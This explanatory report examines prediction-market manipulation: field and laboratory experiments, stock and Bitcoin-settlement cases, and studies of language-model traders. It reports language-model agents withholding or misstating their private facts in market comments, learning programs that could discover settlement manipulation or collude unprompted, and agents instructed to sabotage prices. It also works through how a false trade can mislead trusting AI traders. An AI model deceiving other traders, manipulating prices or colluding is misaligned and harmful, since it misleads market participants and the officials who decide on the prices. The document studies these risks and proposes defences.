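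The experiment ended early when Manifold closed the real-money markets and suspended most trading in them on 13 February 2025, the planned last day of data collection. A full seven days of prices exist for only 89 of the 110 markets, and nobody can know how much of the distortion would have remained after a month or two.

It is also uncertain how far the results apply to the largest exchanges. The real-money markets had only 14 traders each on average when the researchers made their trades. A busy market on Polymarket has far more people watching, which should speed up correction. But Rasooly and Rozzi note that moving the price there would cost much more, which makes the change harder for cautious traders to undo and may make it more convincing. Large exchanges also have markets with little trading. In March 2026 a popular blog quoted a Polymarket price of about 90% on whether the AI company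 Anthropic would reach a valuation of $500 billion. Judging by the offers outstanding later that month, someone could have moved that price to 75% for about $370.

### Why prices stop short of full recovery

When a price is too high, traders may stop selling before it is right, and Rasooly and Rozzi built a model to show why. It has eleven risk-averse traders with $100 each, whose estimates of the event's probability are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The market starts at 50%, an outsider pushes it to 55%, and then one randomly chosen trader at a time adjusts their holdings. On average, only 40% of the push has disappeared by the time the price settles.

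The price doesn't fully recover, partly because traders disagree, but recovery is incomplete even when all eleven are certain the right probability is 50%. At a price of 51%, each trader wants about four No shares, or 44 between them, and the number rises in proportion to the error. They don't want more because each extra share adds to the amount they could lose. The market maker lowers the price by about one point for every 40 No shares it sells. If the price settles x points above 50%, the traders have bought 44x shares and lowered the price by 1.1x points. Starting from an error of 5 points, the remaining error is x = 5 − 1.1x, or about 2.4 points, so reversion is 52%.

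More money from honest traders solves much of this problem. In the version where traders' opinions differ, raising the number of traders from 11 to 61 increased reversion from 40% to 82%. This is a stronger reason to attract many traders than the need for someone to notice the error, which one attentive trader could do.

Traders who learn from the price make recovery less complete. In the model, a trader who starts with an estimate of π and sees a price of p revises the estimate to λp + (1 − λ)π, where λ is the weight on the price. With eleven traders who disagree, reversion falls as λ rises:

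| Weight on the price (λ) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final reversion | 40% | 37% | 33% | 26% | 16% | 0% |

At a weight of 1, everyone accepts the current price, so nobody sees a profit in trading and the false price stays for good. The decline is gentle at first, so a market can tolerate traders who give the price some weight. The market fails when most traders have no other source of information, which is likely in an obscure market. However, the model leaves out news, which in a real market would keep giving traders opinions of their own.

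### A large trader who doesn't change its mind

The outsider in Rasooly and Rozzi's model trades once and leaves. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* simulates a large trader who stays in the market and holds a fixed, mistaken opinion of the contract's value. A hundred ordinary traders receive a new, slightly inaccurate signal of the true probability each round and revise their estimates.

In a simplified version of this market, each trader's order is proportional to its money and to the difference between its estimate and the price. The price settles at the average of everyone's estimates, weighted by money. Suppose the true probability is 50%, and every trader estimates it correctly except one, which has 30% of the money and estimates 60%. The price will be 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 60% = 53%. The distortion equals the mistaken trader's share of the money times the size of its error, and it lasts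 as long as the trader keeps that share and that estimate.

This is fairly reassuring for a market with many well-funded participants. In the simulations, the large trader needed about 40% of all the money to cause a meaningful error, and well-informed traders profited from its presence. But the ordinary traders had an unusual advantage because they received news of the true probability in every round. The ministry's traders might go for months without learning anything new about the tunnel.

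Ordinary traders can also give weight to the market price when they form their estimates, which the study calls herding. Small or moderate herding hardly slowed the recovery. When traders relied on the price alone, the recovery was slower and the price swung back and forth. Slow learners caused a similar problem, though the price followed the truth well until traders gave more than about 80% of the weight to their own previous opinions.

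Even moderate herding can make the lasting distortion larger, though. If ordinary traders weigh the price and accurate outside evidence equally, the equations give a price of 54.6% in the example above, instead of 53%. With a weight of 90% on the price, it would be 58.1%, almost as high as the large trader wants. AI forecasters that receive the market price along with the question, as ForecastBench's do for market questions, could herd in this way.

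A manipulator can choose a more extreme position than the 60% in this example. With 10% of the money, it could cause the same three-point distortion by trading as if the probability were 80%. By the same formula, limiting each trader's share of the money reduces the distortion but can't eliminate it.

### Two large bettors

The large trader in the simulations is wrong by design, but in a real market nobody else can be sure that a large trader is wrong, as two American presidential elections show.

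In the last two weeks of the 2012 campaign, a single account placed about a third of all the money bet on Mitt Romney on Intrade, an Irish exchange, and lost nearly $4 million. The economists David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi examined the exchange's records of individual trades and suspected manipulation. The account kept large offers to buy Romney contracts on the order book, which stopped the price from falling when other people sold. Romney's price was also several points higher on Intrade than on the British exchange Betfair, so someone who only wanted to profit from a Romney victory should have preferred Betfair.

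Betfair did not accept American customers, which weakens that argument. An American who expected Romney to win, or who wanted insurance against it, might have made the same trades on Intrade. Betfair does provide a comparison price, which the New York cases lack. But the two exchanges had different customers, so some of the gap might have existed without this trader.

In 2024 a French trader bet about $45 million on Polymarket that Donald Trump would win the presidential election. The bets temporarily pushed up Trump's price, according to *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*. Many observers suspected that the trader was trying to make Trump look stronger, but he told reporters that he only wanted to make money and thought the polls were missing Trump voters. He had paid for polls that asked people how they expected their neighbours to vote. Trump won, and the trader made tens of millions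 of dollars.

The results of two elections are weak evidence that the Romney buyer was a manipulator and the Trump buyer was not. Suppose that a well-informed buyer would be right 75% of the time and a manipulator 50% of the time. The odds that a buyer was informed should then rise by only half after a win and fall by half after a loss. An observer who started out undecided would put the probability that the buyer was informed at 60% after the win and 33% after the loss.

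The French trader's polls are better evidence that he wanted profit, because a manipulator would have no need to pay for research and keep it private. His use of several accounts fits either motive. He could have been hiding a large order so that others wouldn't raise their prices, or making one person's money look like the opinion of many.

How a trader buys may be a better sign of manipulation than how much it buys. A trader who wants profit tries to buy contracts cheaply and stops when the price reaches its estimate. A manipulator benefits from the price rise itself, so it has reason to buy quickly, pay more than any plausible estimate would justify and trade just before people look at the price. An exchange can check for these patterns if it knows which accounts belong to the same person. The public usually sees only the price, and Polymarket lets people trade under pseudonyms.

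If the French trader's polls were sound, his purchases moved the price closer to the right probability, and anyone who traded to restore the old price made the forecast worse. A quick return to the old price is therefore a good sign only when the original trades made the price less accurate.

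## Manipulation in financial markets

A manipulator who pushes a prediction market's price away from the truth should expect to lose money on its trades. In other financial markets, manipulators have often made money. Some got other traders to buy at the false price, some spread false information, and some held a second contract whose payout depended on the price they had moved. These methods weaken the main deterrent against manipulation, which is the expected loss.

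### Buying in order to look informed

Buying a large number of shares raises their price, but selling them lowers it again, so a trader who does both will usually lose money. Allen and Gale (1992) showed in *Stock Price Manipulation* that an uninformed trader can still profit just by buying and selling, even if all investors are rational. Investors only have to think the buyer might know something. They may then buy too, and the manipulator can sell to them.

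*Stock Market Manipulations* (Aggarwal and Wu, 2006) extends this idea to a market with followers, who have no evidence of their own and try to infer good news from prices, trading volume and rumours. Suppose a share will turn out to be worth either $100 or nothing. There is a 50% chance that it is worth $100 and an insider who knows this buys it, a 10% chance that it is worthless and an insider buys it to manipulate the price, and a 40% chance that it is worthless and no insider trades.

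The share starts at $50. When followers see heavy buying, they put the chance that it is worth $100 at 50/60, or 83%. By the model's formulas, the manipulator buys at $65 and sells at $80 if nine followers compete for shares, but buys at $58 and sells at $67 if there is one. It also trades more shares when there are more followers, so its total profit is more than three times as large with nine followers as with one. The model requires honest insiders to sell early too, because otherwise followers could not mistake a manipulator for an honest insider.

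More traders therefore make manipulation more profitable here, unlike in Hanson and Oprea's model, where the extra traders do their own research. An operator who wants a reliable price needs participants who have their own evidence. A crowd of AI agents that treat every price rise as new information could make the price less reliable.

A manipulator can also profit if purchases move the price more than sales do. *Stock Price Manipulation, Market Microstructure and Asymmetric Information* (Allen and Gorton, 1991) points out that buyers can usually choose when to trade, while some sellers need cash at once. A purchase is then more likely than a sale to come from someone with information, so it moves the price further. A manipulator can therefore buy to push the price up, then sell without pushing it all the way back down.

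A market's own rules can create an opportunity for manipulation. Aggarwal and Wu describe how Citigroup sold €11 billion of European government bonds within two minutes on 2 August 2004, on a trading system that required dealers to keep quoting prices within set limits. The dealers could not lower their prices fast enough. Citigroup later bought back €4 billion of the bonds and made €15 million.

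It is unclear how much manipulators have moved the share prices of large companies by trading alone. In the 1920s, groups of American investors formed *stock pools* to trade particular shares together, and suspicion of these pools led to the current US rules against manipulation. *Market Manipulation*, a study of the pools, found unusually heavy trading but only modest average price rises and no unusual long-run performance. Investigators at the time had searched hard for cases on the New York Stock Exchange, so the weak effect is some evidence that large markets were difficult to manipulate.

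### False information and the cases regulators caught

A manipulator who already owns shares can spread a false story, wait for the price to rise and sell. This takes much less money than moving the price by trading. Aggarwal and Wu describe a New Jersey teenager, Jonathan Lebed, who made $800,000 by posting messages about shares on Yahoo's finance boards on 11 occasions.

Manipulators often combine false stories with trades. In 1999 and 2000, according to American regulators, executives and a promoter of WAMEX, a small company, announced funding that the company had mostly not received, and traded its shares through accounts held in other names. The price rose from $1.375 to a peak of $22, and the group sold 6.9 million shares for a profit of more than $24 million. The trades made the story more credible because investors could see money apparently backing it.

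Aggarwal and Wu collected 142 manipulation cases that the US Securities and Exchange Commission brought between January 1990 and October 2001. About 56% involved rumours. In 40%, manipulators used accounts in other people's names or traded between accounts they controlled. Almost all the manipulators whose aim is known wanted to raise the price. Nearly half the cases involved shares traded outside the main exchanges, where companies had to disclose little, and only three involved shares on the New York Stock Exchange.

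Complete price data exist for 51 of the manipulated shares. The median manipulation lasted 202 days, and the longest lasted more than three years. Prices rose an average of 221% in the first half of the manipulation period and another 174% in the second half, then fell 27% over the following year. A $1 share that followed these averages would have risen to about $8.80 and then fallen to about $6.40, losing only about 30% of its gain.

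But that is a poor estimate of how long a distortion lasts. A few shares that rose many times over strongly influence the averages. Some of the increases may also have had genuine causes, and a year may be too short for investors to learn what a company is worth.

Prices rose more in the most heavily traded shares, which Aggarwal and Wu interpret as evidence that followers help manipulators. But many manipulators were trading with themselves, so heavy trading does not necessarily indicate followers. Rising prices may also have attracted the trading rather than resulted from it.

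The sample contains only people the regulator caught and decided to pursue. Large price rises are more likely to attract an investigation, so the typical undetected manipulation was probably smaller. Because the sample leaves out undetected cases, it also can't show which markets are safest.

### Pushing the last price of the day

Many contracts pay according to a *reference price*, such as the day's closing price on an exchange. Libor was also a reference, but banks influenced it by submitting false answers, whereas moving a closing price takes real trades. A manipulator may accept a loss on those trades if it gains more from the contract.

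Comerton-Forde and Putniņš, in *Pricing accuracy, liquidity and trader behavior with closing price manipulation*, give the example of RT Capital, a Canadian investment firm whose fees were a fixed percentage of its portfolio's value. Its managers pushed up closing prices 53 times in 1998 and 1999, adding more than $38 million to the reported value. On the last trading day of February 1999, they overpaid for shares in one company by about $1,200, which raised the reported value of their holding by $3.2 million.

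Closing prices pushed in this way usually recover the next morning, but by then the fund has recorded its value for the month. Averaging several closing prices does not necessarily prevent manipulation. In 1999 two American companies agreed to set the price of a merger by the average closing price over ten days. A broker whose clients would benefit made the last trade on seven of those days and accounted for 78% of the trading volume over the period.

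In a later paper, also called *Stock Price Manipulation*, Comerton-Forde and Putniņš (2014) estimate that manipulators distort about 1% of closing prices, and that authorities detect and prosecute only a small fraction of the cases. They find that manipulators are most likely to target shares that have low to medium liquidity and that some investors know much more about than others. The regulator's budget strongly affected both manipulation and detection.

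The thesis *Closing price manipulation and the integrity of stock exchanges* gives a similar estimate of 1.1%, with about 300 undetected or unprosecuted manipulations for every prosecuted one. These figures depend heavily on the statistical model used to estimate what investigators missed. The thesis also finds that closing-price manipulation is more common on large exchanges, but that small exchanges detect a higher share of it. A count of prosecutions would therefore make large exchanges look safer than they are.

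### A laboratory test with one manipulator in twelve

Deck and colleagues' manipulator had a third of the money and knew the asset's true value, so their experiment did not show whether a weaker manipulator could do the same damage. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš tested one with neither advantage. Twelve students traded an asset worth 20, 40 or 80 units in rounds of 200 seconds. All started with the same cash and shares, and each got a clue that ruled out one wrong value. In half the rounds, one randomly chosen student earned 15 units for every unit by which the last price exceeded the median price. That student's own trading gains and losses did not count.

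Manipulators often sold shares in the middle of a round to raise cash, then bought aggressively in the last ten seconds. Prices in their rounds were on average 4.8 units further from the asset's true value than prices in sessions without manipulators. The estimated error grew by another 5.5 units in the last ten seconds, though this increase is not statistically significant by itself. The combined increase of 10.3 units was 13% of the asset's value when it was worth 80 and 52% when it was worth 20.

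A single student managed to manipulate the market, whereas in Hanson, Oprea and Porter's experiment half the traders had tried and failed. The student probably succeeded because they had to move only the last price and bore no trading losses. The other traders offered slightly more shares for sale near the end, apparently hoping to sell to a manipulator at a high price, but not enough to cancel the effect.

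The other traders were poor at recognising manipulation. They guessed that a manipulator was present 49% of the time when there was one and 43% of the time when there was not. The possibility of manipulation also made them cautious. Even in rounds without a manipulator, the gap between the best offers to buy and sell was about 8 percentage points wider than in sessions where manipulation was not possible.

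In two further sessions, the experimenters reversed a manipulator's bonus if at least eight of the other eleven traders guessed that the manipulator had traded. Of the students who could manipulate, 22% chose not to, and the rest bought less aggressively and somewhat earlier. Prices were then about as accurate as in the sessions without manipulators.

The traders were still not much better at telling whether the potential manipulator had traded. They made an accusation 65% of the time when it had and 58% of the time when it had not. A penalty can evidently deter manipulators even if detection is unreliable. Outside a laboratory, though, so many false accusations would also drive away honest traders.

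### Bitcoin contracts that settled every five minutes

Prediction markets now offer contracts on financial prices, which give traders a new reason to distort those prices. On 12 February 2026 Polymarket launched a contract that paid $1 if Bitcoin's price was at least as high at the end of a five-minute window as at the start, and nothing otherwise. Polymarket took both prices from Chainlink, a service that combines data from many exchanges.

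Suppose a trader holds "up" contracts, which cost 10 cents each and pay $1 if Bitcoin ends a five-minute window above its starting price. If Bitcoin is slightly below that price with a few seconds left, buying enough of it on Binance, the largest exchange, can lift the price just long enough for the contracts to pay. The increase needed can be small, because half of all windows ended with Bitcoin within 0.066% of its starting price. In a typical window, about 105,000 contracts changed hands, while $3.15 million of Bitcoin traded on Binance.

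Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, compared trading on Binance during the contract's first eight weeks with trading from July to early October 2025, before Polymarket offered any such contracts. After the launch, net buying or selling in the last ten seconds was 50% higher relative to the rest of the window. Price movements in those seconds were 15% larger.

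One-sided trading increased about 3.9 times as much in windows where the contract still traded between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the end, when a push was most likely to decide the result. In those windows, about a quarter of Bitcoin's final price movement reversed within ten seconds, compared with a tenth in the others. Some of the final movement must have reflected real news, so a larger share of the distortion itself probably reversed.

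Dai and colleagues then labelled a window as manipulated if its final trading was in the top tenth for one-sidedness, compared with earlier trading in the same window. In these windows, a side that the market had given at least a 90% chance lost 34% of the time when the late trading went against it. In other windows, such a favourite lost 1% of the time.

This comparison is less conclusive than it looks, because sudden news would also cause one-sided trading and make a favourite lose. When one side had at least a 90% chance, almost exactly half of the unusual bursts of trading supported that side, even though a manipulator had little to gain from supporting it. Ordinary large orders would produce the same even split, so many of the windows labelled as manipulated may not have been manipulated.

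The estimated profits need similar caution. Dai and colleagues classified 821 accounts as manipulators because the accounts had traded in at least five of the labelled windows and made at least $2,000 in them. These accounts made $8.2 million in those windows and roughly broke even in the rest, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. But selecting accounts for their profits also picks up lucky traders, and the $8.2 million excludes Polymarket's fees and any losses the accounts made trading Bitcoin.

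Hedging, the main innocent explanation, fits the evidence poorly. Someone who has sold "up" contracts can buy Bitcoin to limit the risk. But such a trader would normally buy gradually as the risk grew, and would have little reason to buy when the result was almost certain.

Dai and colleagues also built a model in which manipulation makes the Bitcoin price less accurate, partly because the manipulator takes an informed trader's place just before settlement. Unlike Hanson and Oprea, they assume that manipulation attracts no new informed traders. That assumption is reasonable for the last ten seconds of a contract, when nobody has time to do more research.

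### Longer windows and average prices

Dai and colleagues propose making contracts run longer or settling them on an average price. Over a longer period, ordinary trading usually moves the price too far from its starting level for a small push to matter. With a 60-second average, a push in the last ten seconds has a sixth of its former effect on the settlement price.

Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract tests the first remedy, and its switch to average prices in August 2026 tests the second. The table compares trading in the last ten seconds with the pattern before these contracts existed. The estimate for the fifteen-minute contract also adjusts for any general change in trading at times when the contract did not settle.

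| Contract and settlement rule | Increase in one-sided trading | Increase in price movement | Losses by favourites priced at 90% or more when heavy late trading opposed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes, single price (February–April 2026) | 50% | 15% | 34%, against 1% in other windows |
| Five minutes, single price (May–August 2026) | 30% | 7% | 27%, against 0.7% |
| Five minutes, 60-second average (August–October 2026) | 13% | None detectable | 2.5%, against 2% |
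| Fifteen minutes, single price (October 2025–February 2026) | 7% | None detectable | Not reported |

The change of settlement rule is the best evidence that manipulation caused much of the earlier pattern, because real news would have kept moving prices after the switch. The final burst of trading also stopped being larger in the windows where a push could most easily change the result. Dai and colleagues found little sign that traders adapted by spreading their purchases over the whole minute. Publicity may also have discouraged some traders from manipulating prices, since Bloomberg reported the study's first version three weeks before the switch.

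The change in profits is less persuasive. Accounts that met the same definition of a manipulator in the 79 days before the switch made $7.4 million in the labelled windows before it, but only $8,000 in such windows in the 79 days after. Some of that fall was to be expected, because accounts chosen for high past profits tend to do worse later, and only 323 of the 921 were still trading.

The benefit of a longer contract is also hard to separate from other differences between the contracts. If Bitcoin's price moves like a random walk, tripling the window makes the price only about 42% less likely to end within a given small distance of where it started. The increase in one-sided trading was 86% smaller for the fifteen-minute contract, so its length may not fully explain the difference.

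### Programs that discover the push themselves

A trading program that learns by trial and error could discover this tactic without anyone describing it, and without recognizing it as manipulation. Polymarket opens 288 five-minute Bitcoin contracts a day, so the program would quickly learn whether each attempt had made money. If it can trade both the contracts and Bitcoin, and its developers reward it for total profit, it will learn to keep buying Bitcoin shortly before the contracts end, because it loses a little on the Bitcoin and gains a lot on the contracts.

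Dai and colleagues' data do not show whether this has happened, because the public record identifies accounts but not who or what controls them. The 921 accounts in the later sample each traded about 20 contracts a day on average, which suggests that many used software. But a person could have written the tactic into that software.

Manipulation by a program that learned the tactic would be harder to prosecute than the Libor banks' manipulation, because no traders would have exchanged messages about the plan. Investigators would have to rely on patterns in the program's trades or on records of how its developers trained it. Developers could reduce the risk by preventing the program from trading an asset while it holds contracts that settle on that asset's price.

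### Protecting a price that triggers a decision

The ministry could use a week's average price, as Polymarket does, instead of one day's noon price. If a manipulator raised the price by 12 points for an hour, the average would rise by only 0.07 points.

But this protection depends on other traders correcting the price quickly, as they do with Bitcoin. At the slow rate of recovery that Rasooly and Rozzi measured in quieter markets, most of a push made just before the averaging period would remain in the week's average. In a quiet market, the ministry would therefore also need to keep the period's dates secret.

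Moving a price by a given amount costs more in a liquid market, but how far a manipulator needs to move it depends on how close it is to the point where the payment or decision changes. Binance is very liquid, yet traders could still profit from moving its price by a few hundredths of a percent. If the rail price is already 34%, a manipulator needs to raise it by just over one point to pass the ministry's threshold. The ministry could make a small push less valuable by ordering a few more trains for each point the forecast rises, instead of ordering all of them at 35%.

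Surveillance is more useful if it covers participants' financial interests outside the market. RT Capital's overpriced purchases looked like small trading losses to anyone who didn't know about its fees, and a late Bitcoin purchase looks pointless to anyone who doesn't know about the buyer's Polymarket contract. The ministry could require everyone who runs an agent in its market to disclose any interest in the train order, and check unusual trades against those disclosures before it signs the train contract.

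## Whether AI traders correct a false price

Surveillance can help an operator find a manipulator, but a market price recovers only if other traders push it back. In a market full of AI agents, those traders are language models, and evidence about students or racegoers may not apply to them. Language models seem to correct prices well when they have good evidence of their own, and less well when they have to infer what other traders know by watching their trades. No experiment published by early December 2026 seems to have tested them against a capable manipulator rewarded for misleading them.

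### Three traders, each with part of the answer

Galanis had three language models trade contracts on whether a fictional company's profits would exceed one million. The answer depended on three facts, such as whether sales in country A would exceed one million, and each fact was equally likely to be true or false. Every trader knew the rule linking the facts to the answer but saw only some of the facts. They took turns in a fixed order for three, six or nine rounds. Each had £1,000 and traded through the same kind of automated market maker as the ministry's, with b = 100. In January 2026, twelve teams drawn from eight models traded in 1,772 of these markets.

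At all four levels of difficulty, three turns are enough to reach the right answer if every trader moves the price to its own best estimate and draws the right conclusions from earlier prices.

| Level | The answer is Yes if | Each trader sees | Right answer | Prices after turns 1, 2 and 3, in theory | Median probability on the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two facts are true | One fact | Yes | 75%, 100%, 100% | Almost 100% |
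| Medium | All three are true | One fact | No | 25%, 50%, 0% | Almost 100% |
| Hard | All three are true | One fact | Yes | 25%, 50%, 100% | 73% |
| Very hard | Exactly two are true | Two facts | No | 50%, 50%, 0% | 50% |

The medium level is easier than the hard one because the third trader knows its own fact is false, which is enough to determine the answer whatever the other traders have done.

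At the hardest level, all three facts are true. Each trader sees two true facts and can't tell whether two or all three are true. The first trader therefore sets the price at 50%. It would have chosen 0% if both facts it saw were false, so everyone now knows that at least one of them is true. The second trader is equally unsure and leaves the price at 50%.

The third trader can now find the answer by working out what the second trader would have done if the third's missing fact were false. The second trader would have seen that false fact and inferred from the first trader's price that its own missing fact was true. With exactly two true facts, it would have raised the price to 100%. The second trader didn't do this, so the third trader's missing fact must be true and the price should fall to 0%.

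Most people manage no more than two steps of this kind in similar puzzles, and the models did about as well. Teams of more capable models avoided many of the worst errors, but their typical market was no more accurate.

In April 2026 Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. At the medium level, every market finished within ten points of the right answer, compared with 69% in January. The newer models also did better at the easy and hard levels, but at the hardest level only the kind of error changed:

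| Final price at the hardest level | January, all teams | January, four most capable teams | April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 points of the right answer | 18.7% | 22.2% | 16.7% |
| Within 10 points of the wrong answer | 30.3% | 9.0% | 10.4% |
| Between 40% and 60% | 37.6% | 56.2% | 66.0% |

A price of 50% accurately reflects the traders' uncertainty, but it could still lead to a bad decision. The ministry orders trains whenever the price is above 35%, so it would order them even though the traders' combined information showed that the line would not open. Models released since April may do better.

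### A false start and a false trade

Galanis started the price at 30%, 50% or 70%, which is the closest the experiment comes to testing manipulation. In theory the starting price should make no difference, because the first trader moves the price to its own estimate wherever it starts. Galanis found no detectable effect on average, but the test was weak and could have missed an average effect equivalent to multiplying the probability on the right answer by 0.3.

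The starting price did matter at the hardest level, where the worst fifth of markets ended with larger errors when they started at 30%. This happened even though the right answer was No, which made 30% the starting price closest to the truth. The median market did not change. This was one of six such comparisons, so chance could explain it, but a similar effect remained when Galanis added 1,728 more markets.

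One possible explanation is that some models looked at the direction of trades and ignored the resulting price. A first trader who thinks an event has a 50% chance would buy if the price starts at 30%, and a later trader might mistake that purchase for evidence that the event is more likely. If so, a manipulator could sometimes raise a price by first pushing it too low.

Nobody staked money on the starting price, so it gave the traders little reason to think that somebody knew something. But a manipulator's false trade can look like evidence, and Galanis's rules show how much damage that could do.

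At the medium and hard levels, the answer is Yes only if all three facts are true, just as a rail line opens only if the tunnel, the signals and the stations are all ready. Suppose the first trader knows that the tunnel is late but wants the ministry to order trains. It trades as if the tunnel were ready and moves the price from 50% to 25%. The second trader knows that the signals are ready, believes the tunnel is too, and raises the price to 50%. The third knows that the stations are ready and raises the price to almost 100%, even though the line will not open.

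The liar's No shares cost £69 and pay out £110, so it earns £41, only about £29 less than it could have earned by trading honestly. The third trader could lose most of its £1,000. If the two honest traders had used only their own facts, each would have set the price at 25%, below the ministry's threshold. Skill at interpreting trades, which makes a market of honest agents accurate, therefore helps a liar that the other traders trust. A suspicious trader would stop raising the price well short of 100%.

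The same kind of lie can fail at the easy level. If all three facts are true but the first trader pretends its own is false, the other two still make the answer Yes, and traders who reason correctly will move the price to 100%. A market is safer when the honest traders have enough evidence to settle the question without the liar's.

### Withheld and misstated facts

In half the markets, the agents could post public comments as well as write private notes. Their private notes averaged 83.5 words and their public comments 40. The difference in length alone is weak evidence of secrecy, since an agent can reveal a fact in one short sentence. Galanis therefore had another model judge whether the agent revealed its private fact in each comment, withheld it or stated the opposite. Some agents withheld or misstated what they knew, and this was more common at the three harder levels.

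Telling agents the results of the earlier markets multiplied the odds of a less truthful comment by about 2.4. One of those results was that comments had no effect on accuracy, so the agents may have seen less reason to be honest. Instructing agents to plan for their profits over the whole market made no clear difference to their honesty.

The agents did not seem to follow a long-term plan. Markets could last 3, 6 or 9 rounds, and the agents were more truthful in those rounds even when the market would continue. The first two traders were no more truthful on their last turns, when telling the truth could no longer hurt them.

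The traders were told to maximise trading profit and earned no reward for misleading the market. An agent that hid its fact may have been protecting an advantage over its rivals. The experiment shows that language models will sometimes misstate evidence in a market without being told to lie, but not how well they would mislead the market if their goal were a false price.

### Knowing the value and acting on it

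In other experiments, researchers tell the traders what an asset is worth or give them enough information to calculate it. Galanis cites an experiment by Henning and colleagues in which language models were "textbook-rational" and priced an asset close to its true value, in a type of market where people regularly produce bubbles. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports that AI agents show some of the biases of human investors, but that their trades follow their stated expectations more closely than people's do. An AI agent that sees a false price may therefore be more likely than a person to trade against it.

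In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) showed every language-model trader both the price and the true value. The true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. As the researchers replaced more of the random traders with language models, the price stayed closer to the true value. In markets with only language models, the remaining error was 1.3 to 2.1 units, depending on the model.

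This correction depended on the agents trusting the value they saw. When the researchers added comments each round claiming that this value was 25–30% too high, the agents often traded the wrong way, and the average error rose to five to seven times its baseline. The comments also told the agents to use the lower value, so some of them may just have been following an instruction.

Even a trader who knows the true value may not want to correct the price. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in a laboratory market where six traders forecast an asset's price for 50 periods. Each period's price is the average forecast for the next period plus a dividend of 3, all divided by 1.05, so the asset's true value is 60. Traders earn up to 1,300 points a period for forecasting the price accurately and nothing if they miss by more than 7.

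If five traders keep forecasting 70 and the sixth keeps forecasting 60, the price will be 67.9. The five miss the price by about 2 and earn 1,187 points each. The sixth misses it by almost 8 and earns nothing, although it is the only one with the right valuation.

Some advanced models kept the price near 60 when they traded with copies of themselves. But they began to follow trends when they traded with models that did, which could increase their profits and make the price less stable. Some mixed markets formed bubbles even though only a minority of the traders would have produced one on their own.

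The temptation to bet on what other traders will do should be weaker in a prediction market, because a trader who holds a contract until it pays out profits from predicting the event rather than other traders' behavior. The temptation returns if traders plan to sell early, as they might with a rail contract that pays out in two years. An AI trader that expects a manipulator to keep buying could then make more money by buying before the manipulator does than by correcting the price.

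The wait for a payout also affects how much money is available to correct a false price. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026), language models traded contracts whose true probability the experimenter knew. When the payout was two years away instead of four days, the average bias grew by only 0.72 percentage points. But the traders kept 17% of their wealth in the market instead of 75%, which would probably make it easier for a manipulator to outspend them. Paying interest on their positions raised the share to 62%. The ministry could also pay interest, which would be a cheap way to attract traders who would correct false prices.

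Finally, traders may hold back to protect their joint profits. Galanis cites simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which trading programs that learn by trial and error came to collude without being told to, and prices became less efficient. In the earlier example of two informed traders, acting as one would earn each $2.50 instead of $2.36 but leave half of the original uncertainty in the price instead of a third. Traders who collude for this small gain could therefore leave more of a manipulator's distortion in place.

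### Do AI agents follow the crowd?

A market corrects itself less well if its traders copy earlier trades. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated a classic experiment on such copying with language models as the participants. Each participant receives a private clue and sees what earlier participants did. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), the models followed their own clues 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for finance professionals. Cascades, in which participants ignore their clues and copy their predecessors, made up 0–9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'.

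*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with songs. Agents based on 13 models chose four of 48 titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. When they could see how many earlier agents had recommended each song, their choices moved about nine times as far from independent judgment as people's had in a similar study. For 12 of the 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did. Models designed to reason before answering were less susceptible.

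Differences between the two tasks probably explain much of the conflict. Participants in the financial experiment had a clue about the right answer and a reason to use it. The song task had no right answer, so agents lost nothing by following the crowd. The counts also influenced which songs the agents read. AI traders in an obscure market may behave more like the song agents if they have little evidence beyond what others have done, although they would still have money at stake.

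### Saboteurs among small models

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a manipulator. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, bet on questions with two answers, many of them about common misconceptions. The researchers told between one and nine of the copies to identify the correct answer and bet against it.

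With one saboteur among ten traders, the market favoured the right answer 67.6% of the time, give or take about five points. That fell to 59.2% with five saboteurs and 59.6% with nine. The same 67.6% appears for a market with no saboteurs, which may be a mistake, but other markets of ten traders without saboteurs scored 68.0% and 70.4%. One saboteur in ten therefore did little measurable harm, though the experiment could easily have missed a loss of a few points.

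The result with nine saboteurs shows how weak they were. A single honest copy answered correctly 70.2% of the time, so a copy that always bet against its own answer should have bet on the truth only about 30% of the time. Nine of them should usually have moved the market to the wrong answer. The one honest trader may have kept the price up by winning money from them over successive questions. Some saboteurs may also have misunderstood their task. The program bet on whatever each agent named as its "predicted outcome", so a saboteur that entered its honest prediction would have bet on the answer it believed.

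A fixed formula also set the size of every bet, and the saboteurs earned nothing for moving the price. In another version, a program cancelled a saboteur's bet whenever the right answer's price was above 65%, and accuracy with nine saboteurs rose to 75.2%. Begin and colleagues describe this as adversaries deterring themselves, but the agents did not choose to hold back. A real manipulator would have the most reason to trade when the price was right.

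### The experiment that is missing

A proper test would give the manipulator a reason to mislead and the other traders a fair chance to respond. Researchers could give ten AI traders the kind of clues that Deck and colleagues used, let them trade with an automated market maker, and compare the price with the best available estimate. They should first check that ten honest agents get reasonably close to that estimate, because if the honest agents' price always stays near 50%, it contains little information for a manipulator to destroy.

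Nine agents would trade for profit. The tenth, the manipulator, would earn a reward each time another AI system, playing the ministry, read the price and ordered trains that the clues did not justify. In some runs the manipulator would bear its trading losses, and in others it would not. The researchers would separately vary its share of the money, perhaps between 10% and a third, and whether it knew the true answer, to find out which advantage matters most.

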